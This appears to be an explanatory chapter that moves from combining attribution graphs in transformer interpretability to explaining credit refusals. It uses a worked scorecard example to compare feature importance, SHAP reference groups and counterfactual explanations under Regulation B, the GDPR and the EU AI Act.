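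A more basic obstacle to joining graphs is that each one holds the model's attention fixed at its values for one prompt, which makes the effects between internal features linear. Holding X2 fixed in the four-input model would do the same. The graph for x would show a connection of strength 3 from X1 to the output, and the graph for the same case with X2 at −1 would show −3. Joining them requires knowing how the strength depends on X2, which neither graph shows because each holds X2 fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by adding explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

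The nodes themselves may also rarely recur. Li and Subramani repeated their test on internal features of Gemma 2 2B, obtained with a different method, and found them only slightly more consistent across prompts than neurons. Overlaying many graphs could therefore produce a long list of nodes that each appear once or twice.

*applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* reports that a review by several organisations lists combining graphs into a global picture as an open problem. The paper proposes looking for small patterns of connections that occur in many graphs. This avoids matching individual nodes, but two graphs can share a pattern even if their nodes represent quite different things. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* starts from a single graph and runs related prompts to see how its nodes respond. If a node stays active when the wording changes but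 the concept stays the same, it is more likely to represent that concept, at least for the prompts tested.

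## Reasons given to a person for one decision

Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know why, and the lender could answer with several kinds of explanation. A small scorecard shows how much the answers can differ. It awards points for four factors, and the lender approves anyone with a total of at least 100:

| | Credit history | Income | Existing debt | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
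| Maximum | 70 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 170 |
| Average of all applicants | 55 | 22 | 26 | 13 | 116 |
| Ana | 40 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 85 |
| Ben | 70 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 90 |

The lender refuses both Ana and Ben. Suppose points for credit history vary about twice as much between applicants as points for any other factor. Credit history is then the most important feature of the model, but it can't be why the lender refused Ben, who has full points for it. The ranking of the model's most important features is the same for every applicant, including those the lender approved, so it can't explain why the lender refused one person.

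### The US rule on credit denials

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. It isn't enough to write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments behind the rule, which lists a short residence in the area and a recent change of job as examples of useful reasons.

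The official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason because its link to creditworthiness might puzzle the applicant, as the age of a car might.
- The rule sets no number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.
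- If the lender refuses automatically because of one fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must name that fact.
- If a loan officer refuses someone who passed the scorecard, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

The last two points mean that explaining the model does not always explain the decision. If Ana had passed the scorecard but a loan officer had then turned her down, her lowest-scoring factors would be the wrong reasons to give her, even if they described the model accurately.

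### Two comparison groups, two reasons

For scorecards, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, taken either over applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or over all applicants.

Suppose that applicants who just passed averaged 42 points for credit history, 25 for income, 23 for debt and 12 for time at address. Ana's points differ from the two averages as follows:

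| Comparison group | Credit history | Income | Existing debt | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | −2 | −10 | −3 | −2 | −17 |
| All applicants | −15 | −7 | −6 | −3 | −31 |

Income is the main reason under the first method, and credit history is the main reason under the second. Most applicants in this example have good credit histories and pass easily. Those who only just pass tend to have flawed histories like Ana's and make up for them with higher incomes.

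Either notice would comply with the commentary, which also allows any method that produces results substantially similar to those of one of these two. The commentary doesn't require the lender to tell Ana which group it used.

Because the scorecard has no interactions, the numbers in the table are also Ana's SHAP values, with each group as the reference population. Choosing a comparison group therefore also decides where the values that replace masked inputs come from. The applicants who just passed seem the better group for Ana, because comparing her with them shows what got people with similar totals approved, while the average applicant was not close to being refused.

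### The regulator's guidance on complex models

The CFPB had applied the rule to machine learning in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 concerned credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 concerned the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), the CFPB held that lenders using AI often could not simply rely on that checklist.

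The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but states that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents. Liput's July 2026 trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject, but this number may be a mistake for the withdrawn 2022-03.

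Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The amendments mainly concern discrimination, and the CFPB's summary in *Regulations and policy* lists no change to the rules on notices.

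### What European law requires

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice what that meant in practice.

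The Court ruled on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

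A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person affected by the decision may see.

Regulation B allows a notice that names only "income", but such a notice would probably not meet this standard because it does not show how the company used that data.

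Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (*EU AI Act*). Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

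It is less clear when people can start using this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 does not appear among the provisions that the EU postponed that summer. But the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Since Article 86 depends on that classification, a borrower may not be able to rely on it before then, although the GDPR right already applies.

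| Rule | About the system | About the single case |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | No general description | The specific principal reasons for the refusal |
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | The procedure and principles actually applied | Which of the person's data the company used and how, and possibly what different data would have changed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the decision | The main elements of the decision |

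None of the three asks for a ranking of the features that matter most to the model overall.

### Changes that would have altered the decision

The Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. For a model f that approves cases scoring at least t, the usual aim is to find the altered case x′ that solves

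minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

where d measures how large or how difficult the change is.

Ana needs 15 more points. Suppose the scorecard gives one point for each $500 of debt she repays and one for each extra $2,000 of annual income. She could pass by repaying $7,500 or by earning $30,000 more a year. A better credit history could also give her the points, but that might take years. Time at address alone can't give her 15 points, because she already has 10 of the 20 available. If d measures dollars, the counterfactual explanation is "you would have been approved if you had owed $7,500 less".

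So the lender can truthfully give Ana three different answers. Debt is the easiest thing to change, income is where she falls furthest behind applicants who barely passed, and credit history is where she falls furthest behind all applicants.

In a model with interactions, an attribution can name a feature that the person would be worse off changing. For example, a lender might use the four-input model f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4 and approve cases that score at least 2. It would refuse the case x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2), which scores 1.7.

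| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, compared with all cases | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.4 |
| SHAP value, compared with cases that score exactly 2 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.85 | −0.17 |
| Change to this feature alone that reaches 2 | +0.1 | None | None | +0.15 |

Compared with all cases, no factor counts against x. Its score is well above the average of 0, but this lender refuses about 70% of cases. Regulation B's second method could also fail to produce a reason for refusal at any lender that refuses most of its applicants, because an applicant can be above average on every factor and still be refused.

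The second row does produce reasons. Among cases that score exactly 2, the interaction term averages about 1.28, but for x it is only 0.3. SHAP divides the shortfall equally, so X2 ties with X1 as the main reason for the refusal. But X2 is already +1, so an applicant who took the attribution as advice might switch it to −1, which would lower the score to 1.1.

The counterfactual explanation is based on X1, which needs the smallest change. Here it is a form of local sensitivity, because the change needed is the missing 0.3 divided by the slope of 3, or 0.1. This answer also depends on how one chooses to compare changes in different inputs. If raising X1 took twice as much effort per unit as raising X4, the easiest change would be to X4.

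### What an applicant can do with the reasons

An explanation can help a person find mistakes in the data. Suppose Ana's credit file contains someone else's missed payment, which lowered her score by 15 points. Correcting it would bring her total to 100. If the notice were based on all applicants, it would list credit history first, and she would know to check that record. If the lender instead compared her with applicants who just passed and listed the two largest gaps, the notice would mention only income and debt. The counterfactual about debt would not help her find the error either.

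The order of the reasons may matter even when the list is complete. If most of the developers in Okeson and colleagues' study relied on the top of a ranking, an applicant may well rely on the first reasons in a one-page letter.

A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 deals with data errors more directly. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. Ana could then find the missed payment whichever reasons the lender chose to give.

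A counterfactual is more useful than an attribution to someone who wants to be approved next time, because it gives the size and direction of the change needed. But it is only reliable while the lender keeps the same model. Equally accurate models can treat the same person differently, so if the lender retrains its model while Ana is repaying the $7,500, she might still be refused. The change also has to be possible without making something else worse. If Ana works fewer hours to move to a cheaper flat, her debt may fall, but so may her income and the time she has lived at her address.

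A counterfactual is less suitable for someone who wants to challenge the decision. Ben needs 10 more points, which he could gain by repaying $5,000 of debt. He has only 3 points for time at address because he recently moved for work, and with the average of 13 he would have passed with his current debts. He may reasonably object to being refused a loan because he moved. A letter that mentioned only the $5,000 repayment would be accurate, but he would not learn from it that moving had counted against him. Under both of Regulation B's suggested methods, time at address is his third-largest shortfall, so a notice with three or four reasons would include it.
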